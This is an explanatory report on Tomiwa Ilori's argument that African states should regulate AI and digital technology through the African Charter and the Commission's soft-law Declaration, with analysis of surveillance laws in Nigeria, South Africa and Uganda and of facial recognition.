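# Tomiwa Ilori on Human Rights and AI Governance in African States

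## Ilori's work and the African human rights system

Tomiwa Ilori is a Nigerian-trained lawyer who studies how African governments regulate the internet, personal data and surveillance. His central claim is that these governments already have a standard for digital technology, so they do not need to invent or import one. Nearly all of them ratified the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, the main human rights treaty of the African Union's member states. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which interprets the Charter, has since worked out in some detail what the treaty requires online, and Ilori argues that national laws should follow from those requirements.

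Ilori states this most fully in *Protecting digital rights through soft law* (2024), a journal article about the Declaration of Principles on Freedom of Expression and Access to Information in Africa. The Commission adopted the Declaration in 2019 to replace a 2002 version, so lawyers call it the revised Declaration. Ilori uses "digital rights" to mean human rights such as privacy, expression and access to information when people exercise them through digital technologies or when those technologies threaten them. He chose the term partly because "digital" covers more than the internet.

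By contrast, ethics codes for AI ask developers or governments to honour principles such as fairness and transparency, usually with no penalty for ignoring them. *Looking into the crystal ball*, published by the European development policy think tank ECDPM, recommends that African AI laws align with one such text, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. States endorsed the recommendation, but nobody can sue under it. A legal right has a holder, a state that owes something to the holder, and a court or commission that can hear a complaint. The difference is less clear for the revised Declaration because it is soft law, which guides states without binding them as a treaty does. Ilori replies that the Declaration takes its authority from the Charter, which is binding.

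He also warns against copying foreign statutes. In a 2022 essay for Verfassungsblog, *Contextualisation over Replication*, he considered what would happen if African states borrowed the European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms rather than AI. The Act lets a person report illegal content to a platform with a "sufficiently substantiated explanation". Many African countries still have colonial-era offences of sedition, insult and false news, and a report could rest on one of those, leading the platform to delete lawful criticism. The Act also gives regulators access to platform data without, in Ilori's view, enough control by judges. Enforcement is expensive too. He put the EU's initial bill for outside staff to enforce the Act and a companion law at $26 million, before the costs of any national regulator. He added that several African governments spread online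 harms themselves, which gives them a conflict of interest in regulating the problem. He did think African states could copy the fee that the EU charges large platforms for supervising them.

In *AI regulation in Africa*, Yilma and Mutung'u make a parallel argument about AI. More than a dozen African countries and the African Union have adopted AI strategies, often modelled on the EU's approach. The two scholars want regulation based on African realities instead.

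Ilori does not think human rights law is enough on its own. In his September 2021 Techdirt essay, *Social media regulation in African countries will require more than international human rights law*, he asks governments, platforms, civil society and treaty bodies to agree on a typology of harms and on which actors regulate them. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Pretoria Consultations* describes a meeting on a possible international AI bill of rights where some participants went further. They doubted that the human rights approach to AI is viable at all while democratic institutions and cooperation between states are weakening. This is a serious objection to Ilori's position, because his standards depend on governments and regional bodies that are willing to use them.

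### Career and writings

Ilori began by working on legislation at Paradigm Initiative, a Nigerian digital rights group, where he gave legal support to the Digital Rights and Freedom Bill. CIPESA, a technology policy organisation in Kampala, describes the bill as the first digital rights legislation in Africa. Nigeria's parliament passed it, but President Muhammadu Buhari declined to sign it in 2019, and it never became law. During his master's degree, Ilori was a fellow at CIPESA, where he worked on internet freedom across several countries.

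He then spent years at the Centre for Human Rights at the University of Pretoria, first as a doctoral researcher and later as a postdoctoral fellow. The Centre's page *Dr Tomiwa Ilori* lists him as coordinator of its unit on expression, information and digital rights. He wrote most of his published work on the African system in Pretoria. According to Human Rights Watch's page *Tomiwa Ilori*, he later advised the UN human rights office as an expert consultant and is now a senior researcher in the organisation's technology, rights and investigations division.

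Two journal articles carry most of the argument. The earlier one is Ilori's *Framing a human rights approach to communication surveillance laws* (2021), which measures the interception laws of Nigeria, South Africa and Uganda against international standards and finds all three wanting. The other is the 2024 article on soft law. Around them sit shorter pieces, most of them from 2019 to 2022:

- legal commentary, including a December 2019 analysis of a Nigerian bill on internet falsehoods and a 2020 piece on internet access and women's rights
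- policy papers on data protection during the COVID-19 pandemic (2020) and on the social effects of internet shutdowns (2021)
- essays for general readers on cybercrime laws, shutdowns, platforms and censorship

The essays tend to show how a government exploits one legal phrase or one company practice. Ilori's *How social media companies help African governments abuse "disinformation laws"* (2021) is about platforms that swing between ignoring online harms and cracking down broadly on users' speech. A month later, he discussed the phrase "national security" in an essay for Global Voices, *In Nigeria the government weaponises the law against online expression* (2021). He wrote that the Nigerian government had blocked whole websites without trying anything narrower and had shown no verifiable link between the content and the harm it was supposed to cause.

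Ilori's requests to the African Commission changed between 2021 and 2024. In 2021 he wanted it to write comprehensive guidelines on surveillance, and in 2022 a regional document on online harms. By 2024 he was still asking for model laws, but his main request was an implementation plan for the Commission's existing Declaration. He had come to see states' failure to apply standards as a bigger problem than a shortage of them.

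Very little of this work concerns AI directly. Ilori seems to have published no article, essay or interview wholly about AI up to 2026. He mentions it once in the 2024 article, suggesting that states might draw up "national artificial intelligence plans" among their measures to carry out the Declaration. The Berggruen Institute's profile from his Pretoria years, *Tomiwa Ilori*, lists his fields as platform governance, data protection, communication surveillance and the African human rights system. Any account of his approach to AI is therefore mostly extrapolated from his work on other technologies.

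Others have addressed AI directly. Adeola's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights Law in Africa* (2026) covers it at book length from a rights-based perspective. Oyeniyi Abe and Akinyi Eurallyah wrote *Regulating Artificial Intelligence through a Human Rights-Based Approach in Africa*, a title easily mistaken for one of Ilori's. In 2025 the Commission circulated its own draft *Study on human and peoples' rights and artificial intelligence*, in which Ilori has no known role.

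### The Charter, the Commission and the Court

The African Charter dates from 1981 and came into force in 1986. It binds states, not companies. Ilori noted that, as of 2021, only Morocco had not ratified it. Each state that ratifies the Charter must recognise the rights in it and pass laws or take other measures to give effect to them.

The African Commission has eleven expert members and is based in Banjul, The Gambia. Its job is to promote the Charter and protect the rights in it. Article 45 allows it to set principles and rules for solving legal problems about human rights, and it used this power to adopt the revised Declaration. Under Article 62, states must report to it regularly on what they have done to comply.

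The Commission also hears complaints from states, individuals and organisations, which need not be the victims themselves. It first decides whether a complaint is admissible. The most demanding condition is that the complainant must already have tried the domestic courts, unless those courts are unavailable or unduly slow. If the complaint is admissible, the Commission considers the state's reply and decides whether the state violated the Charter. It can recommend compensation or a change in the law, and while a case is pending it can ask the state not to cause irreparable harm. These are recommendations, and the Commission has little beyond publicity and political pressure through the African Union to get a state to follow them.

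The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights, in Arusha, Tanzania, can issue binding orders, including orders to pay compensation, but it is much harder to reach. Only about three fifths of the African Union's members have ratified the separate 1998 protocol that created the Court. Even in those countries, individuals and non-governmental organisations cannot sue directly unless the state has also filed a declaration accepting such cases. About a dozen states have filed one, and several of them, including Rwanda, Tanzania, Benin and Côte d'Ivoire, later withdrew it. Nigeria, South Africa and Uganda, the countries in Ilori's surveillance article, ratified the protocol but had not filed the declaration as of 2025. A complaint from one of their citizens can reach the Court only if the Commission or another body with standing brings it.

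In 2014, in a case that did reach it, the Court ruled for Lohé Issa Konaté, a newspaper editor whom Burkina Faso had imprisoned for defaming a prosecutor, and ordered the state to amend its law. *You cannot use your hand to force the sun to set* (2016), on the law-firm blog CovAfrica, reports the Court's position that states should use criminal defamation laws only as a last resort, and that prison is a disproportionate penalty for speech except in serious and very exceptional circumstances, such as incitement to violence. It also reports that governments across the region had gone on imprisoning social media users regardless.

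### The missing right to privacy

The Charter has no express general right to privacy, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use it to regulate surveillance or AI. Ilori points out that other regional human rights treaties include such a right.

He fills the gap using several sources of privacy protection. Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, prohibits arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy, family, home or correspondence, and Article 60 of the Charter lets the Commission draw on such international law. Within Africa, the children's rights charter and the African Youth Charter each have a privacy article, and the Malabo Convention, the African Union's treaty on cybersecurity and personal data, has a chapter on data protection. The revised Declaration adds principles on privacy, communication surveillance and personal information.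 Many national constitutions, including Nigeria's and South Africa's, also protect privacy.

Together, these instruments do not fully replace the missing article. Two of the treaties cover only the young. The Malabo Convention came into force only in June 2023 and binds only the states that ratify it, and the Declaration is not binding. The UN covenant is the strongest, since it is a binding treaty that protects everyone. But Article 60 is a rule about interpretation, so a complainant before the Commission would be on safer ground presenting a privacy violation as a breach of a right the Charter does contain, such as dignity or liberty. The Court is less restricted, because its protocol allows it to apply any human rights treaty that the state in question has ratified. In Konaté's case it found breaches of both the UN covenant and the Charter.

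### A wrong match by a police camera

A rights-based approach to regulation starts from people's legal rights and the state's duties to respect, protect and fulfil them. In a hypothetical example that is not Ilori's, a police camera in Lagos wrongly matches a market trader's face to that of a wanted robber. Officers arrest her at her stall and hold her for two nights.

Her right to liberty under Article 6 of the Charter is clearly at stake. Her right to privacy under the Nigerian constitution and the UN covenant is also at stake, and would be even without the arrest, because the system scanned her face. If the software makes more mistakes with women, it also raises a question of equal treatment. The state may restrict some of these rights, but only if it meets the limitation test, which requires a basis in law, a legitimate aim, necessity and proportionality.

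Nigeria owes her these duties, but the company that sold the camera does not, because it is not a party to the Charter. To respect her rights, the police must not arrest people based on a match that no officer has checked. To protect them, the government has to control what the company does with the images it collects. To fulfil them, it has to set up oversight and a way for her to get compensation. Under an ethics code, the same incident would be a lapse in accuracy or fairness, and whether anyone was held accountable would depend largely on the company's goodwill.

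The trader would probably start in a Nigerian High Court. Nigeria has enacted the Charter as domestic law, so she could rely on it alongside the constitution. National courts can be the most effective part of the system. South Africa's Constitutional Court, for instance, struck down provisions of the country's interception law after the state spied on a journalist, Sam Sole. She could also go to the Court of Justice of ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, which issues binding judgments and does not make complainants exhaust the national courts first. The African Commission would be open to her after the Nigerian courts had failed her. To use any of these routes, she has to know that a camera picked her out. People who never learn that the state watched them cannot decide whether to seek a remedy, a point Ilori makes about secret surveillance in general.

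Winning in court may not be enough either. In March 2022 the ECOWAS Court ruled against Section 24 of Nigeria's Cybercrimes Act, which had made it a crime to send "grossly offensive" or false messages meant to annoy or insult. Global Voices' *How censorship is limiting digital development in Nigeria* (2025) reports that the ruling prompted the government to narrow the offence in February 2024. It now covers pornographic content and knowingly false messages intended to cause a breakdown of law and order or a threat to life. The Polis Project's *Policing Speech* reports that the government has largely ignored the judgment and still uses the Act against critics. Global Voices also finds continuing problems with how the new wording is applied, so both accounts suggest that enforcement has changed little.

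## How non-binding African standards are meant to guide governments on AI

Nigeria's grudging response to the ECOWAS judgment suggests that even a binding ruling may change little. Yet Ilori rests most of his case on a text that no court can enforce directly. His 2024 article explains why, focusing on digital technology in general. It discusses AI mainly through the work of the African Commission, which included one rule on AI in the revised Declaration in 2019 and has since worked on a separate study.

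### Why Ilori turns to soft law

When the Commission adopted its first Declaration in 2002, only about 1 per cent of people in the region used the internet, so the text dealt with newspapers and broadcasters. Ilori lists seven problems that made a new version necessary:

- internet shutdowns, which more than 30 African countries have imposed since the first recorded case, in Guinea in 2007
- unlawful interception of communications
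- bans on social media platforms in more than 16 countries, including Nigeria's seven-month ban on Twitter from June 2021
- the high price of internet access, while governments underuse the public funds set up to connect underserved areas
- attacks on journalists and media outlets, online and off
- weak protection of personal data, because regulators lack money and capacity or do not yet function
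- overbroad laws on online harms such as disinformation and hate speech, many of them descended from colonial offences

AI is not on the list, though interception and weak data protection both bear on it.

Ilori thinks the form of a law should depend on the need. A treaty suits an urgent problem that calls for strict and specific compliance. The scope of digital rights keeps changing with technology, so he wants "a flexible normative guide for dynamic technologies". He also thinks the existing standards were too scattered across UN and African Union documents for governments to use easily. The revised Declaration gathers them into 43 principles. Governments also can't dismiss them as foreign as easily, because they now come from a body that African states created.

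The point about flexibility applies more to soft law in general than to this Declaration. Ilori concedes that the Declaration's constant use of "shall" leaves states little discretion, but argues that governments and others can adapt it to their own settings.

Ilori then divides soft law into primary and secondary, following the legal scholar Dinah Shelton. Primary soft law consists of texts, such as declarations, model laws and guidelines, that an organisation addresses to all its members to set new standards or clarify vague ones. Secondary soft law consists of the recommendations and general comments in which a supervisory body explains a particular right. He also classifies soft law by author, placing the Declaration among texts by bodies that states have set up by treaty. Because the Declaration is also primary soft law, he calls it a "higher" form of soft law.

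That ranking is debatable. Ilori names the Commission as one of the supervisory bodies that produce secondary soft law, and much of the Declaration elaborates one existing right, the right to information and expression in Article 9 of the Charter. Eleven commissioners adopted it without a vote of the member states. Even if his classification is correct, a higher rank gives the Declaration more legitimacy but doesn't make it easier to enforce.

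### From the Charter to national law

The Commission (ACHPR) used its powers under Articles 45 and 60 of the Charter to produce the *Declaration of Principles on Freedom of Expression and Access to Information* (2019). Its introduction describes such principles as ones "upon which African States may base their legislation". The word "may" is a weakness because it makes using them optional. A state risks breaching a treaty if it ignores a principle that spells out what Article 9 already requires, but the Commission has to rely on persuasion when a principle goes further than the Charter, as the ones on privacy arguably do.

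Principle 43 asks states to give effect to the Declaration through legislative, administrative, judicial and other measures. A parliament can rewrite a statute to match the Declaration, and a judge can use it as a guide when interpreting Article 9 or a similar right in a national constitution. Governments must also describe the measures they have taken in their periodic reports to the Commission under Article 62.

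Ilori adds that if domestic law conflicts with international standards, the international standards prevail. He cites Principle 4, but it gives priority to whichever provision most favours expression or access to information, and that could be the domestic one. A judge's power to set aside a statute also has to come from the country's own constitution or legislation, not from a non-binding text.

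State reporting works badly. According to ACHPR's *Final Communiqué of the 87th Ordinary Session* (2026), seven of 54 states were up to date in May 2026 and five were under review. The other 42 had at least one report overdue. Eighteen of them owed more than three, and six had never reported. Seven states were also up to date a year earlier, according to ACHPR's *Final Communiqué of the 83rd Ordinary Session* (2025). Some governments eventually clear their backlog with a single report. ACHPR's *Final Communiqué of the 86th Ordinary Session* (2026), for example, records the Commission's observations on a Tunisian report covering 2006 to 2024. With a gap that long, an AI system could be obsolete before the Commission questioned the government about it through this process.

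### The plan Ilori wants

Ilori thinks the Declaration needs national law reform to take effect. He wants parliaments to repeal the offences of sedition, insult, false news and criminal defamation, and to amend loosely worded offences such as cyberstalking. He also wants them to bring telecommunications and surveillance laws into line with human rights standards and to pass dedicated data protection laws where they have none.

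Ilori proposes digital rights workshops for the courts, and in particular region-wide training for the judges who approve surveillance requests. Existing interception laws usually assign these approvals to one designated judicial officer, so a fairly small programme could reach most of the judges involved. He also asks the Commission to publish the records of the negotiations over the Declaration, which would help officials and lawyers understand the reasoning behind each principle.

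Ilori is wary of adding procedures that slow down protection. His main administrative proposal is for each country's national human rights institution to have a digital rights desk, which would carry out the plan and help the government with its reports. Philanthropic organisations and private companies could help fund the desks under rules that protect the desks' integrity. Those rules would need to be strict, since technology companies are likely donors and a desk's work would include examining their conduct. He also includes principles for human rights impact assessments and national AI plans under "other measures".

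The Commission would combine all of this in an implementation plan and could try it first in pilot countries. Ilori's precedent is the model law on access to information that the Commission adopted in 2013, when, by his count, only four African countries had a dedicated law on the subject. The Commission promoted the model law in six pilot countries, and by 2022 more than half of African countries had such a law. Ilori admits that other factors may have contributed, and he does not compare the pilot countries with the rest. This is still the best evidence in the article that a non-binding text can influence national statutes, although a country can pass an access law and still refuse requests for information.

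The Commission does not appear to have taken up the proposal. None of the communiqués from its ordinary sessions between May 2025 and July 2026 mentions an implementation plan for the Declaration. Commissioners have worked on compliance more generally. In July 2026 they reviewed draft guidelines for a database to track the Commission's recommendations, according to ACHPR's *Final communiqué of the 88th ordinary session* (2026).

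### What the Declaration requires on AI

The Declaration's only rule on AI is Principle 39(6). It requires states to make sure that internet intermediaries respect human rights law when they develop or use "artificial intelligence, algorithms and other similar technologies". The technology must not infringe freedom of expression, access to information or other rights. The Declaration does not define internet intermediaries, but lawyers generally use the term for companies that carry, host or help people find content made by others, such as network providers, social media platforms and search engines.

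The rule therefore covers a platform's recommendation system, a search engine's ranking and automatic filters that delete posts. Suppose a filter removes a video of soldiers beating protesters because it classified the footage as violent. Under Principle 39(3), the state should already have required the platform to offer an appeal and an effective remedy. The duty falls on the state, so the person who posted the video could not rely on the Declaration to sue the platform.

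Principle 39(6) applies only to internet intermediaries, so it leaves out most other uses of AI. It does not cover a police force that uses facial recognition, a ministry that scores welfare claims or an army that selects targets with software. Banks, hospitals and employers also fall outside it unless they run an online platform. The principle does not give anyone a right to an explanation or to human review.

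Chatbots are harder to fit within the rule. Another paragraph of Principle 39 protects intermediaries from having to monitor content "which they have not authored or otherwise modified", which suggests that the ACHPR had in mind companies that handle other people's words, while a chatbot composes its own. The rule would apply more easily to a search engine that puts an AI-written answer above its results, because a search engine is plainly an intermediary already.

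Other principles partly fill this gap. Principle 42 calls for data protection laws that let people learn in detail how their information is being processed, object to the processing and correct mistakes. A woman denied a benefit by a scoring system could use such a law to correct her recorded income, but the principle does not expressly entitle her to learn how the system weighed it. Principles 26 and 29 cover information held by public bodies, including their decisions and spending, so a journalist could ask what a ministry paid for the system and who supplied it. The ministry might refuse on grounds of commercial interest, law enforcement or national security, but under Principle 33 it must show that the harm outweighs the public interest in disclosure. Principle 41 restricts communication surveillance regardless of the technology the state uses.

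Ilori does not discuss Principle 39(6), the rule on AI, in his article. He treats Principle 39 as part of the response to shutdowns, platform bans and bad laws on online harms, so it is unknown whether he would read 39(6) more broadly.

### Resolution 473 and the unfinished study

The Commission went much further in February 2021 with Resolution 473 (ACHPR 2021), which noted that the use of AI in criminal justice, policing, border control and elections affects rights under the Charter. It called on states to make the development and use of AI compatible with the Charter, whoever the user is, and to ensure that people can easily understand decisions that affect them. It also urged states to adapt imported systems to African needs and to take African values seriously when they write rules for AI. The preamble mentions Ubuntu, a southern African ethic that treats a person's humanity as bound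 up with that of others. The African Union was to develop a regional regulatory framework.

The Commission's most demanding request is that all AI with far-reaching consequences for people remain under "meaningful human control", which it wants codified as a human rights principle. It first used the phrase in 2015, about machines that select human targets or use force. Resolution 473 extends the idea beyond weapons without defining it. An official who approves every decision has meaningful control on most readings, but it is unclear whether an official who can only switch the system off does.

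Resolution 473 "calls on", "urges" and "appeals to" states, while the Declaration uses "shall". In Ilori's scheme, the resolution would probably count as secondary soft law because it consists of recommendations from a supervisory body. This makes his argument harder to apply to AI, since the Declaration, which supposedly has higher status, barely covers the subject.

In the same resolution the Commission promised a study that would lead to guidelines and norms. Two commissioners, Solomon Ayele Dersso and Ourveena Geereesha Topsy-Sonoo, led the work. The Centre for Human Rights, where Ilori used to work, gave technical support and organised the expert meetings. The Commission invited comments on the draft until 8 May 2025.

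The draft from the African Commission on Human and Peoples’ Rights is about 145 pages long and goes through the Charter right by right, from dignity and fair trial to work and health. It also covers the rights the Charter gives to peoples, such as development and self-determination. The opening part describes possible benefits of AI, including better diagnosis in remote areas and more accurate voter registration, and risks, including mass surveillance, biased policing and the loss of low-skilled jobs. It particularly emphasizes the problem of dependence on foreign companies that take data from Africans, often without proper consent, and give little back.

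Because of that concern, the draft's early recommendations call for strong data protection laws, AI systems that support many African languages, and local expertise so that governments depend less on imported systems. The draft also cautions that much of the population has basic needs that AI cannot meet. The final part covers the obligations of states, companies and individuals, and whether existing law is adequate to govern AI. Ilori's approach depends on the answer, since he wants governments to build on standards they already have.

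Several civil society groups responded. The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL) prepared its *Comments and Input* with several members of the Digital Rights Alliance Africa, including CIPESA. The press freedom group MISA also followed the draft, and in *African Commission study on AI and emerging technologies in Africa* (2025) it called for rules that safeguard data privacy and for governments to give AI more priority in their development plans. In July 2025, MISA answered a separate Commission consultation on AI and freedom of expression. It asked for AI systems designed with input from marginalised groups and people with disabilities, and for a media industry code under which outlets would label AI-generated content.

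The study was probably still a draft in late 2026. The communiqués of the six ordinary sessions from May 2025 to July 2026 do not list it among the documents the Commission adopted. A further session closed in Dakar on 21 October 2026, according to APAnews' *African Human Rights Commission Session ends in Dakar* (2026), but it is unclear whether commissioners considered the study there. Meanwhile, the Commission has been drafting narrower texts. In March 2026 it reviewed guidelines on access to data, and in July it reviewed draft guidelines on information integrity and the responsibilities of technology companies. These texts are close to the more specific instruments that Ilori urged the Commission to develop from the Declaration.

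### Slow treaties and weak enforcement

Ilori acknowledges the usual criticisms of soft law, which are that its drafters are unaccountable and unrepresentative, that it may conflict with existing law, and that nobody can enforce it. His most convincing response is on representation. A team of 15 drafted the Declaration, and the Commission asked every state party for comments and held validation workshops in Maputo, Windhoek and Banjul. But he does not report how many governments replied, and inviting them to comment does not establish that they consented.

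Ilori responds to the question of enforcement by citing Principle 43, which prescribes legislative, administrative and judicial measures. This is circular, because Principle 43 is no more binding than the rest of the Declaration. The implementation plan is a better answer, but it is only a proposal.

The history of the Malabo Convention is a stronger argument for his position. The African Union adopted the treaty in June 2014, but it needed fifteen ratifications to take effect, and the fifteenth, from Mauritania, came only in May 2023. The treaty entered into force the next month and bound little more than a quarter of the Union's members. The Declaration addressed every party to the Charter from the day the Commission adopted it. But the treaty binds the states that ratify it, and it contains a rule on automated decisions, which the Declaration lacks.

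Soft law avoids the wait for ratification, but drafting it can still take years. The Commission first decided to modify the old Declaration in 2012 and finished in 2019. By July 2026, more than five years after Resolution 473, it had not announced a final AI study at any of its ordinary sessions. The argument that soft law is flexible does not fully account for how much AI systems changed in that time.

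The doubts that participants raised at the July 2025 Pretoria consultation apply to both treaties and soft law. If democratic institutions are weakening, a government that ignores a declaration may well ignore a convention too. But judges, journalists and campaigners can use soft law without waiting for their government to ratify anything, though they still need courts that will rule against the state and some freedom to publish. Ilori cites assessments by the American organisation Freedom House in which only South Africa, among the African countries covered, kept a "free" rating for internet freedom from 2009 to 2021. The Declaration will probably have most effect in countries like South Africa, where conditions are already comparatively good.

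## Testing surveillance and facial recognition against human rights law

Ilori applies the Declaration in most detail to surveillance. In his 2021 article, he calls communication surveillance "a necessary evil" in any society where crime is possible. He uses a UN special rapporteur's definition of it as monitoring, intercepting, collecting, preserving or retaining information that travels over communications networks. He accepts that the police may sometimes do this to prevent serious harm, and that they can't always tell the target. But he objects that the need for secrecy has crowded out accountability.

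Ilori made a similar case for general readers in a shorter essay, *Rethinking policy interventions on communications surveillance in Africa*. He argued that international law accepts surveillance in the public interest, provided there are checks on it. He cited research by Citizen Lab, a Canadian group that investigates spyware, which linked seven African countries to the Israeli surveillance company Circles. Given the combined power of states and a surveillance industry worth $12 billion, he wrote, regulation "seems far-fetched". He put his hopes in laws passed by parliaments and in civil society groups that take governments to court.

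### The limitation test

The UN covenant's article on privacy doesn't list the conditions for a lawful interference. Ilori takes them from the rules for restricting other rights, such as freedom of movement and association, and a restriction has to meet all of them.

It starts with legality. A law must authorise the surveillance clearly enough for people to know when the state may watch them. Ilori wants that law to cover seven matters:

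- the offences and activities that justify surveillance
- the categories of people the state may target
- a time limit
- how officials examine, use and store the material
- precautions when third parties handle it
- when officials must destroy it
- an independent supervisor whom the legislature appoints

He also wants parliament to pass the law itself, because the public has little say in regulations that an agency issues.

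Next, the state needs a legitimate aim, a requirement almost any government can formally meet. National security, public safety, crime prevention and the rights of others qualify, and Ilori also lists public morals and economic well-being.

Necessity and proportionality are harder to satisfy. Mutuma (2025), in *Protecting human rights amid the rise of artificial intelligence surveillance in Africa*, divides them into three questions: whether the measure can achieve its aim, whether it is the least restrictive way of doing so, and whether the harm to the person exceeds the benefit. If a kidnapper phones a family to demand a ransom, tapping that number for a week could well lead the police to him. The tap is probably necessary if ordinary call records would not do the same, and it is proportionate if officers discard unrelated calls. Tapping every phone in the district might also find him,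 but it would fail on the second and third questions.

Principle 41 of the Declaration turns this into rules for surveillance. It forbids "indiscriminate and untargeted" collection of people's communications. Targeted surveillance requires a reasonable suspicion of serious crime "or any other legitimate aim", and those last words leave governments a good deal of room. The authorising law must provide for:

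- approval in advance by an independent judge
- due process
- limits on time, manner, place and scope
- notice to the person within a reasonable time after the surveillance ends
- openness about how the state uses its powers
- regular review by an independent body

Ilori adds requirements from a set of 13 principles that two campaign groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Article 19, analysed in 2014. Judges usually hear surveillance requests without the target present, so he wants a lawyer to argue for the target. In an emergency, the police could begin surveillance before a judge approves it, but they would have to seek approval promptly. He also asks for an effective remedy, a ban on using illegally intercepted material in court, and an end to rules that make phone companies build networks the state can tap. He treats these standards as cumulative, so a law must meet all of them.

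Ilori presents the additions as part of Principle 41, but they only loosely match its text. The principle has three paragraphs, yet several of his references are to a fourth, fifth or sixth. The principle also does not expressly mention a lawyer for the absent target or the exclusion of evidence, so a government could accept the Declaration in full and still dispute some of what he asks for.

### Three interception laws

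Ilori measured Nigeria's 2019 interception regulations, South Africa's 2002 interception act and Uganda's 2010 interception act against these standards. The table gives his main findings. It covers the South African act as it stood before the Constitutional Court's 2021 ruling.

| | Nigeria | South Africa | Uganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the law | Communications regulator | Parliament | Parliament |
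| Judge approves in advance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge can approve afterwards in an emergency | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lawyer for the absent target | No | No | No |
| Notice after surveillance | No | No | No |
| Rules on destroying data | Yes | No | No |
| Right to a remedy | Yes | No | No |
| Who receives reports | Attorney-General | Minister and a parliamentary committee | No provision |
| Courts can admit illegal intercepts | Yes | Yes | Yes |

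Nigeria's regulations are fairly detailed. Their main weakness is that the Attorney-General, a member of the government, supervises the government's own surveillance. The regulations also require operators to make messages interceptable and to decrypt them. Ilori worries that the emergency procedure could encourage officers to intercept unlawfully and get a judge's approval later. In 2018 Nigeria's Court of Appeal rejected a challenge to a separate power, in the Cybercrimes Act, to demand data from service providers, but one judge wrote that any departure from privacy needs due process and adequate legal checks. The challengers, who included Ilori's former employer Paradigm Initiative, appealed to the Supreme Court.

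Uganda's act meets only two of the seven legality requirements. It specifies the grounds for surveillance and sets a time limit. Ilori also cites reports that the government spied on opposition leaders in a secret 2011 operation, and that officials visited the German maker of the spyware FinFisher.

Ilori mostly checks whether a law contains a given provision, which reveals little about how the law works in practice. Nigeria's rules are better than Uganda's on paper, but his earlier research found that Nigeria spent 127 billion naira (about $308 million) on surveillance equipment between 2014 and 2017 without clear guidance on its use.

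Ilori proposes reform at three levels. The African Commission would write detailed guidelines or a model law, which governments could adapt and campaigners could use to hold governments to account. Nigeria's National Assembly would pass a dedicated surveillance act, while South Africa and Uganda would amend their existing surveillance laws after wide consultation. Judges, legislators and executive officials would receive training.

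### The amaBhungane judgment

South Africa's Constitutional Court had already done part of this work. The amaBhungane Centre for Investigative Journalism had brought a case over the spying on Sam Sole, its managing partner. On 4 February 2021 the Court found five defects in the interception act. The act did not require anyone to notify people after the surveillance had ended. It did not secure the independence of the judge who approved surveillance requests, or make up for the target's absence from the hearing. Its rules for using, storing and destroying intercepted material were inadequate, and it gave no special protection to lawyers and journalists, who need to protect their clients and sources.

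The Court gave Parliament three years to amend the act. In the meantime, it required the authorities to notify people within 90 days of an interception order expiring, unless a judge allowed a delay. It also held that the state's bulk interception of communications was unlawful because no legislation authorised it.

The Court applied South Africa's own constitution. Ilori compared the ruling with Principle 41, and the two are close on notice, judicial independence and one-sided hearings. He thinks the judges should also have examined the lack of an effective remedy, of an independent supervisor answerable to parliament, and of safeguards against illegal access. He also writes that soon after the ruling, one journalist had her laptops stolen from her home and another was reportedly under surveillance after investigating corruption in police intelligence.

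The judgment has since become a standard for assessing surveillance laws elsewhere. *Special Focus* (Ilori and Killander, 2025) introduces six articles on communication surveillance in the *African Human Rights Law Journal*. In one, Saki uses the South African case to test Zimbabwe's interception act of 2007, which has similar wording. Mudau covers surveillance and elections in Zimbabwe, Basimanyane covers Uganda, and Makunya and Sindani argue that constitutional review could help overturn repressive laws in Francophone countries. Kainja's article on Malawi is less encouraging for Ilori's strategy of going to court. He finds that civil society groups there do little on digital rights, partly because they lack money and technical knowledge.

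The remaining article, by Mutuma, is about AI. The editors' short summary of it seems to be the closest Ilori has come to writing about AI surveillance. The editors agree that smart policing may help against crime and terrorism, and call for clearer regulation and institutions to prevent abuse.

### From messages to faces

Older surveillance was limited because somebody had to watch the footage or listen to the calls. Mutuma, who teaches law at the University of Nairobi, points out that AI removes much of this work and cost. He counts at least 14 African states that have started using smart policing or "safe city" systems. His examples of political abuse come from Uganda and Zambia, where officials intercepted opponents' private communications with help from technicians of the Chinese company Huawei. These examples show more about interception than about AI, but Uganda also bought a facial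 recognition system from Huawei for $126 million.

Facial recognition software finds a face in an image, converts it into a set of numbers and compares those numbers with the ones for faces on file. It reports a match when the two sets are similar enough. Unlike a phone tap, which targets a phone number the police have already chosen, the software has to scan everyone in a crowd to find one wanted person. It does this at a distance and usually without their knowledge.

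Errors also add up at this scale. If a network scans 100,000 faces a day and wrongly matches one in every thousand to a watchlist, it produces about 100 false alerts a day. If ten people on the list also pass the cameras that day and the software correctly matches nine of them, only about one alert in twelve is correct.

Linking the cameras to a population register lets the police put a name to almost any adult. In ADF (2026), a magazine published by the US military's Africa Command, the journalist Heidi Swart says stored footage combined with a register can give "an accurate map of a person's movements over time". South Africa may soon use facial recognition on moving cameras as well. Burt (2026), in *South Africa seeks facial recognition for police body, dashboard cameras*, reports that the state's IT agency is looking for a supplier.

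Much of Ilori's test also applies to facial recognition. The four steps apply to any restriction of privacy, including a face scan. Rules on third parties matter at least as much for facial recognition as for phone taps, since foreign companies supply most of the systems. Principle 41's limits on time, manner, place and scope also suit cameras well. For example, a judge could let the police look for twelve named suspects at one railway station for one weekend.

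Other parts need adapting because Principle 41 protects "a person's communications", and walking down a street is not a communication. A lawyer could argue that a networked camera fits Ilori's definition because it generates information over a communications network, but the Declaration's general principle on privacy is a firmer basis.

Individual suspicion is the hardest requirement to apply to facial recognition. If the ban on indiscriminate collection extends to faces, live scanning of a public square is unlawful even with a judge's approval. A more permissive reading would treat only the people on the watchlist as targets and require the system to delete everyone else's data immediately. Ilori has not chosen between these readings. The amaBhungane judgment doesn't settle the question either, because the court ruled against bulk interception for lack of any law authorising it. Searching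 stored footage for a single suspect fits the requirement more easily, since a judge can approve it much like a phone tap, although the footage still shows everyone else.

The rules on notice would have to change too. The police can't write to 100,000 passers-by, but they could put up signs at the site and notify anyone they identified or searched for. A facial recognition law should also require accuracy tests on local people and require an officer to check the match before any arrest, which there is little reason to include in an interception law.

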